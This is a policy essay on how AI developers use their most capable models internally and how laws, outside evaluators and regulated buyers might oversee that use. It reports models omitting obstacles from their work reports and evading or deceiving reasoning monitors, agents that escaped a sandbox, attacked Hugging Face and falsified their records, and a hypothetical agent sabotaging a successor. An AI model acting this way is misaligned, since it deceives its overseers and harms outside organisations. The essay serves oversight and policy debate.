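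OpenAI also shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to release in October. Exame's *Cientista-chefe da OpenAI propõe limite até IA ser mais segura* (2026), citing the Wall Street Journal, reports that the model had done worse in safety tests. Less than two months later, on 17 November, the company released GPT-6.2 Astra. thezvi's *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* quotes OpenAI's finding that the new model performed about as well as GPT-6 Astra on most alignment tests. But it was more likely to omit known obstacles when reporting on its work, and in some tests it was better at evading monitors that read its reasoning. The published comparison is with GPT-6 Astra, so GPT-6.2 Astra may still be safer than the shelved model. But the delay did not produce a model that was clearly better behaved than GPT-6 Astra, which was already on sale.

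Anthropic's position changed over the year. Axios' *Safety guardrails loosen as AI rivalries grows* (2026) quotes its revised policy, which commits the company to delaying development only while it believes it has a significant lead. In August, Anthropic said its most capable models would not require a pause if it followed the safeguards in its risk report, according to Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026). On 30 November, Amodei announced that Anthropic had delayed its next model's pretraining (the first and most expensive stage of training) by at least six weeks.

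WPXI's *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns* reports that Amodei wanted time to improve security and alignment, and that no incident prompted the delay. He called the six-week delay substantial because American developers are rarely more than a few months apart. According to UA.News' *A six-week pause and a "cap" on superintelligence* (2026), Anthropic is also moving well over 100 employees to safety, security and related work, although smaller-scale research continues.

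Of all these decisions, Anthropic's does the most to postpone a more dangerous model, and the extra security should make theft harder. But it does not stop staff from using Models 3 and 4, which Anthropic had already trained. The blog techtrenches.dev also objects that outsiders can't verify the delay, because nobody outside the company saw the original schedule. It accepts that Anthropic probably did postpone something, however, because the company's share prospectus had mentioned a delay of over a month in October, and a false statement there could have legal consequences.

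### Keeping the most capable models inside for good

Some staff at Anthropic and OpenAI now doubt that their best models should ever be released. *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe* (Mills, Axios, 24 November 2026) cites more than two dozen people familiar with the internal debates. They described unreleased models that were far more powerful than public ones and difficult or impossible to control in internal tests. They said some models hid their reasoning or wrote a misleading version of it to satisfy monitors. Staff were debating whether to reserve future models for internal use or to stop training new ones.

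The report relies on anonymous sources and contains no test results, so it is weak evidence of how severe the problem is. But the claim about monitors fits what OpenAI disclosed about GPT-6.2 Astra. Neither company has announced a general halt to releases, as Exame's *Novas IAs já são poderosas demais para serem lançadas* (2026) notes.

If the sources are right, the reasons for withholding these models are also reasons not to trust the models with internal research. A model that can deceive its monitors could do so while writing a successor's training code, where it might do more lasting harm than it would working for a customer. Anthropic similarly told Axios that "keeping a model internal doesn't make it safe" and that the company's responsibility begins in training and covers its own use of models.

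Another option is to sell limited products for business, science or mathematics without giving customers the full model. This would reduce misuse and bring in revenue, but outsiders would learn little about what the model could do, and staff would still have full access to it. On 22 November, OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, proposed instead that developers agree on a common capability limit and not exceed it until they can monitor their models better. Such a limit would apply to both internal and public models, but developers would first have to agree on how to measure capability, and each uses different data.

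## What the law requires of developers' internal use

Some laws cover a developer's use of its own models. The EU's AI Act and California's SB 53 were in force by early December 2026. New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027, and Illinois has enacted a similar law, SB 315. These laws mostly require companies to describe their risks and report certain failures. They largely leave it to the companies to decide how safe an internal model has to be. Transformer pointed out that OpenAI had no legal duty to pause its long-running model in 2026.

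### Why product law usually starts at sale

A sale is a convenient starting point for regulation because it is easy to prove, it exposes people outside the company to the product, and there is normally a finished version to inspect by then. Kwon and Casper argue that AI laws have inherited this approach, along with its assumption that a company finishes developing a product before anyone uses it. That assumption is wrong for an internal agent that does useful work while helping to build its successor.

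Regulation starts much earlier in some industries. Kwon and Casper note that American nuclear plants have government inspectors on site, and that drug companies must submit their trial plans to the regulator before testing begins. Stix and colleagues draw similar lessons from the rules on pathogens, chemicals and pesticides. In the United States, a laboratory must register with the government before holding the most dangerous pathogens, even if it never sells anything. A company must generally notify the Environmental Protection Agency at least 90 days before manufacturing a new chemical, although small amounts for research are exempt. Outdoor trials of an unapproved pesticide generally require a permit if they cover more than ten acres.

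These examples show that the law can regulate possession and testing as well as sale. But those rules depend on things an inspector can identify or measure, such as a listed organism or the size of a field. There is no agreed equivalent for the internal use of AI. Several laws cover models based on the computing power used to train them, but that figure gives little idea of what a company later lets a model do.

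### What each law covers

Most of the terms in this table come from Kwon and Casper's reading of the legal texts.

| | EU AI Act and its Code of Practice | California's SB 53 | New York's RAISE Act |
|---|---|---|---|
| Companies covered | Providers of general-purpose models that pose "systemic risk" | Developers of models trained with over 10^26 operations; most duties on internal use apply only above $500 million in annual revenue | Nearly the same, for models developed, deployed or operating in New York |
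| Regular disclosures | Safety framework and model reports, to the EU's AI Office | Public safety framework; confidential summaries of internal risks, to the Governor's Office of Emergency Services | Public safety framework; confidential summaries, to the Department of Financial Services |
| Frequency | When a model or its risks change materially | Framework reviewed yearly; summaries normally every three months | Framework reviewed yearly; summaries every three months |
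| Deadline for reporting incidents | 2 to 15 days, depending on severity | 15 days, or 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger | 72 hours, or 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger |
| Maximum penalty | €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million for later violations |
| In force in early December 2026 | Yes | Yes | No |

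Under the EU rules, a company with a turnover of €20 billion could be fined €600 million, hundreds of times California's maximum for one violation. The AI Office has been able to enforce the act since 2 August 2026. An industry specialist quoted in Help Net Security's *How to report an AI Act violation in the EU* (2026) expects the office to issue more corrective orders than large fines in the first year.

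The AI Act applies when a provider "puts into service" an AI system, and defines that phrase to include supply "for own use". A developer that gives its staff a coding agent seems to be doing this. For general-purpose models, as opposed to the systems built around them, the provision on scope mentions only placing a model on the market. But under the act's preamble, a model counts as placed on the market once its provider has built it into a system and put that system into service. Staff rarely use a model without connecting it to tools, so Kwon and Casper conclude that the act would cover most models in operational use inside a company, though this reading is untested.

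The act has two research exemptions. One covers systems built and used solely for scientific research. Kwon and Casper think this would include a model created for a safety experiment, but not an agent that speeds up work on a commercial product. The other covers research and testing before anyone sells a system or puts it into service. A developer could argue that this exempts evaluations of unreleased models, where most of the known break-ins of 2026 began.

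The Code of Practice sets out how companies that sign it can comply with the act. Signatories must assess and reduce risks throughout a model's life, but they decide for themselves how much risk is acceptable. *What Should Frontier AI Developers Disclose About Internal Deployments?* (Charnock, Moreno and colleagues, 2026) says that signatories must also describe in their model reports how they have used a model to develop, oversee or evaluate other models. These descriptions would help regulators investigate whether one model could have corrupted another.

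Kwon and Casper say that a detailed model report is due only when a company places the model on the market. For a model used only internally, regulators would mainly get a general description of the company's safety procedures. This fits awkwardly with the preamble, because if internal use counts as placing a model on the market, it should require the detailed report too. Guidance from the AI Office could settle the question.

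SB 53 requires a large developer's public framework to explain how it manages catastrophic risk from using its own models internally, including the risk that a model evades oversight. The developer must also review its risk assessments and safeguards when it decides to release a model or "use it extensively internally". It must provide summaries every three months or on "another reasonable schedule" that it chooses, according to Cal OES's *California Cybersecurity Integration Center*. The RAISE Act has nearly identical provisions on internal use. It also requires large developers to register every two years, but it lacks SB 53's whistleblower protections.

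SB 315 adds independent audits from January 2028. According to Transformer, the auditors will check whether companies follow their own safety plans, but not whether the plans are good enough.

### Unclear scope

Neither California nor New York defines "extensive" internal use. Suppose ten researchers let a model write all the code that trains its successor, while 2,000 employees use another model to draft emails. The first use is much more relevant to catastrophic risk, but a company could plausibly call either use extensive, or neither.

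Kwon and Casper suggest two ways to make it clearer when a law applies. The law could depend on what a system does, such as whether the company relies on its work or whether the system can reach sensitive infrastructure. This would target the danger better, but regulators would depend on the company's description. The law could instead apply once a company had used a certain amount of computing power to run the model. That would be easier to verify but might miss an agent that did a small amount of critical work.

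### One-off assessments of systems that keep changing

Staff can change an internal model every day, whereas a released model usually comes in fixed versions because customers need it to behave predictably. In an example from Kwon and Casper, a company assesses a system in January, then trains it further and connects it to new tools throughout February. By March the system may be able to do much more, but the company need not have disclosed anything if it considered each change minor. The company may also have made several variants of the original model with different abilities.

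The EU's code handles this better than the state laws do, because access to new tools or more computing power can trigger an update. But the company still decides whether a change is material. Quarterly summaries don't depend on that judgement, but they can arrive too late. About two months passed between the first note that OpenAI's agents left for one another and the end of the attack on Hugging Face, so all of this could have happened between two summaries.

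Kwon and Casper's alternative is continuous oversight. Companies would keep records of changes, tests and incidents, and regulators would periodically inspect the records. This would cost more and require inspectors who understood them.

### Regulators' dependence on what companies tell them

A regulator can demand documents about a dangerous internal model only if it has some reason to think the model exists. The proposed federal Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act would let the Department of Energy request a developer's code, training data and weights, but its main sanction is a ban on releasing models without complying. Kwon and Casper point out that a company could break the law for years with a model it never released, and officials might never find out. Officials will learn from New York's register which companies to watch, but not which models those companies use.

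California receives summaries rather than the underlying test results, and Transformer reports that one science adviser reviews them. An earlier version of SB 53 would have made these summaries public, but companies opposed the provision and lawmakers dropped it. At a hearing in August 2026, Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, who chairs the state assembly's privacy committee, said it was unclear whether anyone was complying with the law, according to Mission Local.

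Outsiders can check compliance more easily once a model is public. Fortune (2026) reported that in February 2026 a watchdog group, the Midas Project, alleged that OpenAI had released GPT-5.3-Codex without safeguards that its own framework required. Under SB 53, large developers must follow their published frameworks, so the release would be a violation if the allegation is true. If OpenAI had used the model only internally, the group would have had no release to compare with the framework.

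Employees may therefore be the only people who can report a violation involving an internal model. SB 53 requires large developers to give staff who manage serious safety risks an anonymous way to raise concerns. The AI Office also has a secure inbox where insiders can report anonymously. Both channels work only if someone recognises the problem and is willing to risk their career to report it.

### Whether OpenAI had to report the Hugging Face attack

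The three state laws use the same definition of a "critical safety incident", so they would probably give the same answer. In Arnold and Llerena (2026), in *When Reporting an AI Security Incident Is Not Mandatory*, two lawyers at the Institute for Law & AI explain that three of the four kinds of incident require actual harm, such as injury or death. The attack on Hugging Face caused none of the required kinds. The remaining kind has three conditions:

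- The model deceived its developer in order to subvert the developer's controls or monitoring.
- It did so outside an evaluation designed to elicit this behaviour.
- The incident showed a materially increased risk of catastrophe, which the law defines as death or serious injury to more than 50 people, or more than $1 billion in damage.

In July, Arnold and Llerena thought the attack might meet the first condition, but nobody outside OpenAI yet knew whether the agents had tried to hide their actions. Wijk and colleagues later found that some agents had falsified records of what they did. This strengthens the case for deception, though OpenAI could reply that the agents were trying to fool a test's scorer rather than the company's security staff.

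Lawyers and journalists disagree about the second condition. KQED's *How OpenAI's Models Escaped Their Sandbox and Slipped Past California's AI Law* takes it to exclude the kind of evaluation OpenAI was running. Arnold and Llerena read the exclusion more narrowly. They think it doesn't cover this test, which OpenAI designed to measure hacking rather than to provoke deception. Their reading fits the wording better. A broad exclusion for evaluations would also remove much of the law's value, since models under test often lack their usual safeguards.

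Arnold and Llerena consider the third condition the hardest to meet. The attack did little financial damage, and almost any gain in a model's abilities arguably increases the risk of catastrophe somewhat. On 10 August, a senior official at California's Office of Emergency Services told lawmakers that the attack "did not meet the threshold" for reporting. Wijk and colleagues published their findings about two weeks later, but those findings bear mainly on deception and leave it unclear whether the attack met the third condition.

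OpenAI probably did not have to report the attack in California. It had no duty to report it in New York or Illinois, because California's SB 53 was the only one of the three states' laws then in force.

The EU rules are more demanding, but experts disagree about whether they applied. Herbosch (2026), in *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting*, argues that the attack was reportable but that future incidents may not be. The case for a duty to report is stronger because the attack involved GPT-5.6 Sol, which OpenAI had already put on the market. An attack by unreleased models alone would raise all the uncertainties about the rules' scope. The duty already existed in July, although the AI Office could not yet enforce it.

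An official said in The Indian Express's *EU in talks with OpenAI, Anthropic after rogue AI agent hacks* that both companies had told the European Commission about their incidents before the public knew. But an informal briefing may contain much less than a formal report. Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Questions OpenAI, Anthropic* (2026) relays a Euronews report that the AI Office found the companies' voluntary disclosures insufficient. By mid-October the office had sent both companies requests for information about their security, outside evaluations and monitoring.

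OpenAI has been inconsistent in reporting other incidents. It filed a report after agents used a German wiki for software developers as a message board. Researchers counted 14,666 edits by 3,103 agents, according to ABC Color's *Bruselas recibe un informe de OpenAI* (2026). But OpenAI filed no formal report on the RubyGems incident, a Commission spokesperson told Euractiv. Euractiv's *OpenAI n'a pas signalé un incident de sécurité* notes that the act is not entirely clear about how serious an incident has to be before it must be reported.

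Arnold and Llerena want a much lower threshold, with companies reporting events that reveal unexpected dangerous capabilities or security failures even if nobody is hurt. To limit the burden, a company could send a short notice first and the details after it had dealt with the emergency. Officials would also need powers to investigate, because existing laws require companies to report little more than a date and a brief summary.

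### What researchers want developers to disclose

The state laws specify little about what a summary of internal risk should contain. Charnock and colleagues propose questions about what internal models can do, how staff use them, what safeguards apply and who governs their use. The questions cover any model that does sensitive work such as AI research or generating training data, even if customers can also use it. This avoids a loophole in definitions limited to models kept inside the company.

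They would start with four disclosures that they think would be especially useful and cheap:

- the worrying behaviours a company monitors, and its planned response to them
- how internal models' abilities differ from those of public models
- the safeguards on internal models
- the proportion of changes to the training process that a human expert reviews, and how

The last of these is the most relevant to the danger that agents could corrupt a successor. If the proportion of changes that people reviewed fell from 90 to 20 per cent in a year, regulators would know that the company was relying much more on AI to check AI, even if no incident had occurred. But the number alone would not show how careful those reviews were.

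Charnock and colleagues want a new report whenever internal use changes significantly, and at least every 90 days. The public would get a summary, while regulators and trusted assessors would get the sensitive details. A report could be short if little had changed.

### Objections to more disclosure

Developers have legitimate secrets to protect. A report on how a company divides its computing power could reveal its research strategy, and news that it had moved much of that power to internal research might push rivals to do the same. Confidential reporting, which other industries already use, reduces this problem. California's Office of Emergency Services must also leave trade secrets out of the reports it sends to lawmakers, according to the statute's text on Counsel Stack.

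Security is a stronger objection to publishing details. An attacker could use a description of a company's monitors to avoid them, and Charnock and colleagues warn that a misaligned model might do so too. They say that information about how a company trains a model to behave seldom reveals a weakness, but the design of its monitors often could. Only regulators or trusted assessors would receive details of the monitors' design, and they would need good security themselves.

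The cost of complying is uncertain. Charnock and colleagues do not estimate it, but expect most of it to come when a company first lists its internal models and sets up a reporting process. Large developers already produce much of the required material for their public safety documents. Smaller companies might find the work harder, which is one reason to limit most duties to companies with high revenue.

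Another objection is that reports achieve little without a minimum standard of safety. A California State Assembly analysis of SB 53 confirms that the bill set no particular standards and asked developers to explain "whether and how" they manage catastrophic risks. A company could therefore comply by accurately describing weak precautions. It might also avoid looking closely for problems it would have to disclose.

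In *Trust but Verify*, a Carnegie Endowment report, Singer, Bateman and colleagues (2026) give the main argument for starting with disclosure anyway. AI changes so quickly that lawmakers could lock in the wrong standards, while evidence from companies' reports would help them write better ones. This is a reasonable defence of a first law, but it works only if officials can verify what companies tell them. Charnock and colleagues think companies have little incentive to mislead, because a written report could later be used against them. That seems too optimistic for internal models, since outsiders would seldom have anything to check the report against.

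### Attempts to change the law

California could have had stricter rules. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed an earlier bill, SB 1047, in 2024. It would have required annual outside audits and the ability to shut a model down. Its author, Scott Wiener, told Mission Local that it would have covered the Hugging Face attack. In September 2026 Newsom signed two bills that create a state framework for independent AI auditing, according to AI Central's *Safety or Smoke and Mirrors?*

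Engadget's *OpenAI calls for California to strengthen its AI safety laws* reports that OpenAI now wants SB 53 to also require developers to monitor models during training and evaluation for conduct that could breach another organisation's security and expose its confidential data. This would address attacks like the one on Hugging Face. It would do less about an agent that falsified research or tampered with a successor model's training data, because no outside organisation would be involved.

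In Congress, the AI Kill Switch Act would require developers to be able to shut their systems down and to report incidents within 15 days. Defying an emergency order could cost a company up to $20 million a day. HotHardware's *Lawmakers Push AI Kill Switch Bill Following OpenAI Security Breach* describes the bill as covering companies that make the technology available to third parties, so it might not cover a model that its developer used only internally. Senators were also drafting a bill in September that would give developers a duty to minimise catastrophic risks. Congress had apparently passed neither bill by early December. An executive order that President Trump signed in December 2025 discourages states from regulating AI, and Broadband Breakfast's *Author of California AI Legislation Calls Trump Executive Order 'Outrageous'* (2026) describes the order as a threat to SB 53.

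### The White House accord and embedded evaluators

On 29 September 2026, executives of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, SpaceXAI and Nvidia signed a voluntary accord at the White House. They pledged to monitor what their AI systems can do and whether the systems follow human intentions, and to work with "an independent external auditor or evaluator", according to NPR's *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* (2026). CNBC's *AIs quiet safety gatekeepers are stepping into the spotlight* (2026) notes that the accord did not specify who would pay the evaluators, how much access they would get or whom they would report to.

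Anthropic and OpenAI had already promised to let outside evaluators work inside their companies. Anthropic's first choice was the consulting firm Accenture, which it pays directly. Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue* reports that Anthropic and Accenture already run a joint business group. In an open letter, a group of evaluators argued that firms doing this work should have no other significant business with the developer, a standard Accenture would not meet. Anthropic is also discussing trials with non-profits that would use their own money.

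METR has the strongest terms of any of these evaluators. Six of its researchers have Anthropic laptops, office space and access similar to that of the company's own risk assessors, according to UA.News' *Anthropic grants six METR researchers employee-level access*. Anthropic has given up its right to block METR's reports. It can still ask METR to remove certain information, such as customer data and details of a model's architecture, but METR may publicly describe the kind of information removed and say whether it considers the cuts justified. By contrast, the biosafety group SecureBio does narrower reviews and needs Anthropic's permission to publish.

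OpenAI's agreements with its four assessors are more restrictive. A team of six from Apollo Research is working inside the company for four months to examine whether models could covertly work against their developer and whether the safeguards would catch them. Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026) reports that OpenAI chooses which employees Apollo can speak to and may withhold information for security or commercial reasons. According to thezvi, OpenAI can't make Apollo remove a finding simply because it is unfavourable. But Apollo can publish what it learns from employees only if OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently. If OpenAI refuses to confirm something, Apollo may say so.

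Evaluators' access is less useful if employees are afraid to talk to them. In October, OpenAI dismissed three people for allegedly mishandling sensitive information. Two of them said publicly that they believed the real reason was how they had communicated with outside evaluators, which OpenAI disputes.

These arrangements give outsiders far more information about internal models than any of the laws do, but no statute requires the companies to continue them or to act on what the evaluators find. SB 53 could make the arrangements more binding, because it requires large developers to follow their published safety frameworks. If a developer wrote the evaluators' access into its framework, California could penalise it for denying that access. The developer could still change the framework, but would have to publish the new version within 30 days.

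## Which of these risks the caution of regulated buyers can reach

Customers can set conditions that the law does not. The most demanding customers are regulated buyers, such as banks, insurers and hospitals, which answer to a regulator for how they use AI. These buyers limit what an agent may do and want to be able to reconstruct what it did. Their conditions can make customers' agents much safer, but they barely affect how a developer uses its own agents.

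### What cautious buyers ask for

After the attack on Hugging Face, several large and mid-sized American banks set up teams to study how OpenAI's models had escaped and whether their own systems had similar weaknesses. Hindustan Times' *US banks tighten AI agent controls after OpenAI and Hugging Face incidents* reports that the banks then gave agents narrower credentials, separated them from critical systems, and limited how long they could run and how much work they could do. The banks also record which systems an agent opened, what it did there and whether a person approved, and keep those records where the agent can't alter them.

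Banks are also reviewing "kill switches" that disconnect a faulty agent. Because a shutdown can interrupt their work, they are testing backup processes for lending, fraud detection and financial-crime reviews. These backups address one of the main worries about a shared fault, that institutions might no longer be able to manage without their agents.

Contracts add conditions for the supplier. *The EU AI Act Beyond Europe* (2026), a guide for organisations outside the EU, recommends that buyers secure these terms, among others:

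- rights to audit the system and see how the supplier tested it
- notice of security incidents and of material changes to the model
- control over subcontractors
- retention of records
- help with moving to another supplier
- remedies if the supplier fails to meet its obligations

The guide cites the EU's rules on outsourcing and operational resilience in finance as a model for written responsibilities, access rights and exit arrangements. Other guidance also focuses on how firms use AI. PYMNTS's *Banks See Risk in Dependence on Big Tech’s AI Capabilities* reports that the EU's markets regulator warned investment firms in 2024 about biased algorithms, poor data and opaque decisions by their staff.

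These buyers have entered the market despite their caution. S&P Global's *AI and banking* cites a January 2025 survey in which 54 per cent of financial firms had deployed AI initiatives, compared with 46 per cent across all sectors. Financial firms also abandoned a relatively high share of their AI projects.

Nearly all of these terms cover the buyer's use of the product. An audit clause might let a hospital inspect the log of an agent that changed a prescription, but not normally the log of another agent that had written training data for the same model a year earlier, inside the developer. Legal advice on Mondaq (2026), published two days after OpenAI disclosed the Hugging Face attack, tells businesses to "locate the risk in the environment, not the model". That is a sensible way for a business to protect itself from its own agents, but it leaves the developer to manage the risk in the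 developer's own environment.

### The argument that the gravest risk stays out of reach

If the most serious risk comes from agents that developers use internally, the caution of regulated buyers may not reduce it. The premises are that a developer needs no outside approval to use its own agents, gains from faster research even if no customer buys an autonomous agent, and does not have to sell its best model.

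The first premise is largely true. The laws on internal use mostly require developers to describe and report risks, so a developer can usually decide for itself when its staff may start using a model. Anthropic has an unusual internal check in the form of a trust that has no financial interest in the company but can generally elect and remove a majority of the directors, according to its share-sale prospectus, *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026). But Mowshowitz (2026) notes in *Anthropic Files Its S-1* that the founders and employees together can overrule the trust. Customers have no part in either arrangement.

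Developers depend on the companies that rent them chips. From early 2027, for example, either side will be able to give 90 days' notice to end SpaceXAI's contract to supply Anthropic with computing power. A supplier could in theory use such a right to object to dangerous internal work, but it also earns money from that work, so it has little commercial reason to do so.

The third premise needs a qualification. Anthropic's heavy internal use of Model 2 shows that a company can benefit from a model it does not sell, but the company must still sell something good enough to keep its customers. Anthropic's revenue grew by 45 per cent in the third quarter of 2026. Mowshowitz considers this slow for Anthropic and attributes it partly to customers' dislike of several Claude models and to the strength of OpenAI's Astra. A developer can therefore hold back its best model only while its second-best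 keeps up with rivals' products, though it can use the best model to improve the one it sells.

Buyers' caution may even make it easier for developers to withhold a model from sale. If banks refuse to give a powerful new agent much autonomy, its developer loses less revenue by using it only internally.

### How developers divide their computing power

The second premise, that a developer gains from its own use regardless of what customers buy, is easier to test because companies and analysts have published spending figures. The table combines Epoch AI's estimates for OpenAI with figures for Anthropic from the Tom's Hardware article *Anthropic’s IPO filing shows most of its compute goes to R&D*.

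| Developer and period | Serving users | Research, training and internal use |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, 2024 | About a quarter | About three-quarters |
| OpenAI, 2025 | About half | About half |
| Anthropic, first half of 2025 | At most 49% | At least 51% |
| Anthropic, first half of 2026 | At most 34% | At least 66% |

The 2025 estimate for OpenAI comes from Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026). Jacobs, in *OpenAI made $13 billion in 2025 and lost $21 billion doing it*, reports that OpenAI's leaked accounts for that year list $19.18 billion for research and development and $7.5 billion for the cost of revenue. These figures look more lopsided, but research and development spending can include salaries and other costs besides computing, so they do not contradict an even split. The figures for Anthropic are partly Tom's Hardware's estimates, and "serving users" includes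 free access.

The two companies moved in opposite directions. OpenAI devoted a larger share to its users in 2025 than in 2024, while Anthropic's spending on research, training and internal use grew about fivefold in a year and its spending on paying customers grew only 2.3-fold. Part of Anthropic's shift came from serving each customer becoming cheaper. But the company told investors that demand exceeded its available computing power and that all its work drew on a single shared pool, so each chip it used for research could have served a paying customer instead. Anthropic's shift fits the direction of Greenblatt's prediction that companies would use more of their computing power internally, although customers still receive far more than the very small share he expected after full automation.

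These shares do not measure how much internal agents do, because research computing includes training runs and experiments that people may have designed. Epoch AI found that most of OpenAI's research computing in 2024 went to experiments and other research instead of final training runs. Business Standard's *Anthropic's internal Claude usage value exceeds monthly employee costs* gives a more direct figure. Since April 2026, Anthropic's internal use of Claude, valued at the prices customers pay, has been worth more each month than its staff's pay, excluding stock. The value of that use rose more than 250-fold between January and September.

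Anthropic told investors that this internal use "compounds" its gains because each version of Claude helps to build the next. In Mowshowitz's reading of the prospectus, self-improving AI is the core of the business plan, and the company expects to lose to rivals without it. Customers' reluctance therefore doesn't remove the incentive to automate research. *AI can do the work. Companies still aren't sure they trust it* argues that record results on long tasks will not by themselves persuade companies to hand over control, but a developer doesn't need to wait for those companies before automating its own research.

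Anthropic does need its customers' money. Kahn (2026), in *Anthropic's S-1 makes clear it's on the hook for billions in compute*, points out that the company is committed to enormous cloud contracts while its customers can leave at any time. Tom's Hardware estimates that its five largest computing deals will cost an average of $103 billion a year once suppliers deliver the capacity, more than twice its annualized second-quarter revenue. Mowshowitz puts its cash at $131 billion, which would pay for those five deals for about 15 months if it had no revenue.

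But cautious customers rarely stop buying. Many pay for each token, so they still pay when a person has to approve every step. Suppose regulated buyers supplied a fifth of Anthropic's $16.3 billion revenue in the first half of 2026, and caution halved their spending. The company would have lost about $1.6 billion, and its remaining revenue would have exceeded its whole computing bill of $8.95 billion. Caution on that scale could slow the company's growth but would not force it to stop using agents for research.

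### What caution does to each threat

Buyers' caution works best where the buyer controls the agent, so the table separates risks that arise within the developer's company from those that arise after a sale.

| Threat | Effect of buyers' caution | Why |
|---|---|---|
| An internal agent corrupts a successor | Not at all | Buyers have no control over who or what writes the training code and data |
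| A corrupted successor harms people after release | Partly | Narrow permissions limit its reach at cautious buyers, but not elsewhere |
| Rogue deployment inside the developer | Not at all | The agents run on machines the buyer can't inspect |
| Rogue deployment inside a buyer's systems | Directly | The buyer controls credentials, logs and shutdown |
| Common-cause failure among customers' agents | Partly | Approval and backup processes limit the damage, but buyers may share the same faulty model |
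| Misuse by other customers | Partly | Strong security makes buyers harder to attack, but attackers do not adopt their rules |
| Misuse by the developer's insiders, or theft of weights | Not at all | A buyer's rules do not bind the insider or thief |
| Errors and distorted advice in government use | Partly | Officials can test models and review their work, but hidden slants are hard to see |
| Deliberate abuse of power by a government | Not at all, if its leaders want it | The buyer is then the source of the danger |

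A large regulated buyer can also push for fewer restrictions, as the Pentagon did with Claude. Careful procurement protects the buyer's interests, which may conflict with the public's.

How far caution reduces the harm from a common-cause failure depends largely on how many buyers are cautious. Suppose customers run a million agents on one model, 300,000 of them at regulated buyers whose controls stop 90 per cent of harmful actions. If a shared fault made every agent attempt one harmful action, 30,000 would succeed at the regulated buyers and 700,000 elsewhere. The controls would protect those buyers well but reduce the total number of successful harmful actions by only 27 per cent. Their caution would matter more if regulated buyers ran most of the systems on which lives depend.

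Caution can also concentrate the risk. If every bank compares the same safety records and test results, many may choose the same model. Kim and colleagues found that more accurate models tend to make the same mistakes, so choosing different suppliers may help less than banks expect. S&P Global lists "herding of automated actions" and financial instability among the risks of AI agents in banking. A person approving an agent's payments at one bank could find each one plausible without seeing that agents at 20 other banks were making the same mistake.

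In 2024, European bank executives were already calling dependence on a few technology companies one of their biggest risks. ING's chief analytics officer, Bahadir Yilmaz, said that banks needed to be able to switch suppliers, PYMNTS reports. Being able to switch helps a bank recover after it discovers a fault, but it helps less when a fault hits many banks within an hour.

### Whether customers reacted to the incidents of 2026

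As far as is known, the banks reacted to the incidents by tightening control of their own agents. One person told Hindustan Times that the Hugging Face attack had a "chilling effect" on banks' adoption of the newest models. None of the measures the newspaper's sources described involved asking OpenAI how it supervises agents in training or research. This is weak evidence that no bank asked, because banks and suppliers usually keep their negotiations private.

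Some buyers may have looked for other suppliers. PYMNTS's *Banks Bet on Open AI After OpenAI's Own Hack* links the attack to banks' interest in open models. A bank that runs an open-weight model on its own machines depends less on the developer from day to day, but the model still carries any flaw that agents introduced during its development.

The lawyers' advice on Mondaq comes closer to putting pressure on internal conduct. It recommends security and vendor reviews before a business connects an AI tool to sensitive data, and urges businesses to reward suppliers that disclose near misses. If enough customers rewarded disclosure, developers would have a commercial reason to report internal failures. However, customers can't penalise a company for hiding an incident they never hear about. They may also mistakenly punish a company that reports its incidents, because its record will look worse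 than that of a rival that kept quiet.

There is apparently no public case of a developer changing its internal practice because customers demanded it. OpenAI tightened its research controls after its agents attacked other companies, and Anthropic said it delayed training to improve security and alignment. Fear of losing customers may have contributed to both decisions, particularly Anthropic's, since it was preparing to sell shares, but neither company gave it as the reason.

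### Writing internal conduct into contracts

Buyers could ask for much more than they do, and they have a good commercial reason to. If an internal agent has corrupted a model, the model is a defective product, and tests of the finished model may not find the defect. Drug makers face a similar problem with ingredients, so they audit their suppliers' factories as well as testing the ingredients they receive. A bank could likewise argue that it needs to know how a developer supervises the agents that build the model it buys.

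Public procurement offers a possible template. *The urban right to AI* (2026) proposes that a city's contracts for AI in public spaces give the city and independent reviewers access to models, data, logs and staff. The review rights would extend to any supplier whose work is "material to the system". The contract would also name an office with the power to pause use, require a correction or end the arrangement. An internal agent that writes training data does work material to the finished model, so a buyer could adapt these clauses to cover it.

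Such a contract might require the developer to monitor every internal agent that can alter training, have people review a minimum share of changes to the training process, and tell buyers promptly about serious internal incidents. It would have to cover unreleased models explicitly, because a contract about the product alone would not apply to a model that only staff use.

Large buyers have some leverage over developers. About 250 customers each spend at least $10 million a year with Anthropic, or at least $2.5 billion in total, according to Hindustan Times' *Anthropic’s IPO filing opens the books on what it costs to build*. Losing one of them would cost the company at least ten times California's maximum fine for a single violation of SB 53. A developer can't run its internal research differently for each customer, so a concession to one buyer about that research would protect everyone.

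That last advantage also weakens each buyer's motive to insist on strict terms. A bank that did so might pay more, or wait longer for a model, while its competitors got the same protection without doing either. The bank might also be too small a customer to influence Anthropic. The Indian Express' *What Anthropic’s IPO filing reveals about its soaring revenues* reports that over 11,900 customers each brought in at least $100,000 in the year to September 2026. Some buyers get Claude through Amazon, Google or Microsoft, so their contract may be with a reseller that has no control over Anthropic's research.

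Verification is harder still. *Anthropic says its model Claude is helping to build the next version* (Huamani, 2026) reports that Anthropic had about 30,000 agents doing research and engineering in August 2026. Suppose three of them were sabotaging a successor and an auditor examined the records of 300 chosen at random. The auditor would have about a 3 per cent chance of picking at least one of the three, and would then have to recognise the sabotage. Automated monitors could cover every agent, but the auditor would have to trust the monitors.

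Thousands of customers could not each send auditors into the company, and Anthropic would hardly want to admit auditors from Amazon, Google and Microsoft, which also compete with it. Customers could instead rely on one independent evaluator. Anthropic and OpenAI already host outside evaluators, so a contract could require the developer to maintain their access and leave them free to report whether it has withheld anything important. A customer could check whether the developer had met those terms much more easily than whether it had kept a promise to supervise agents well. This arrangement would still depend on the evaluators' judgement, and METR needed 11 weeks just to study the speed of Anthropic's research.

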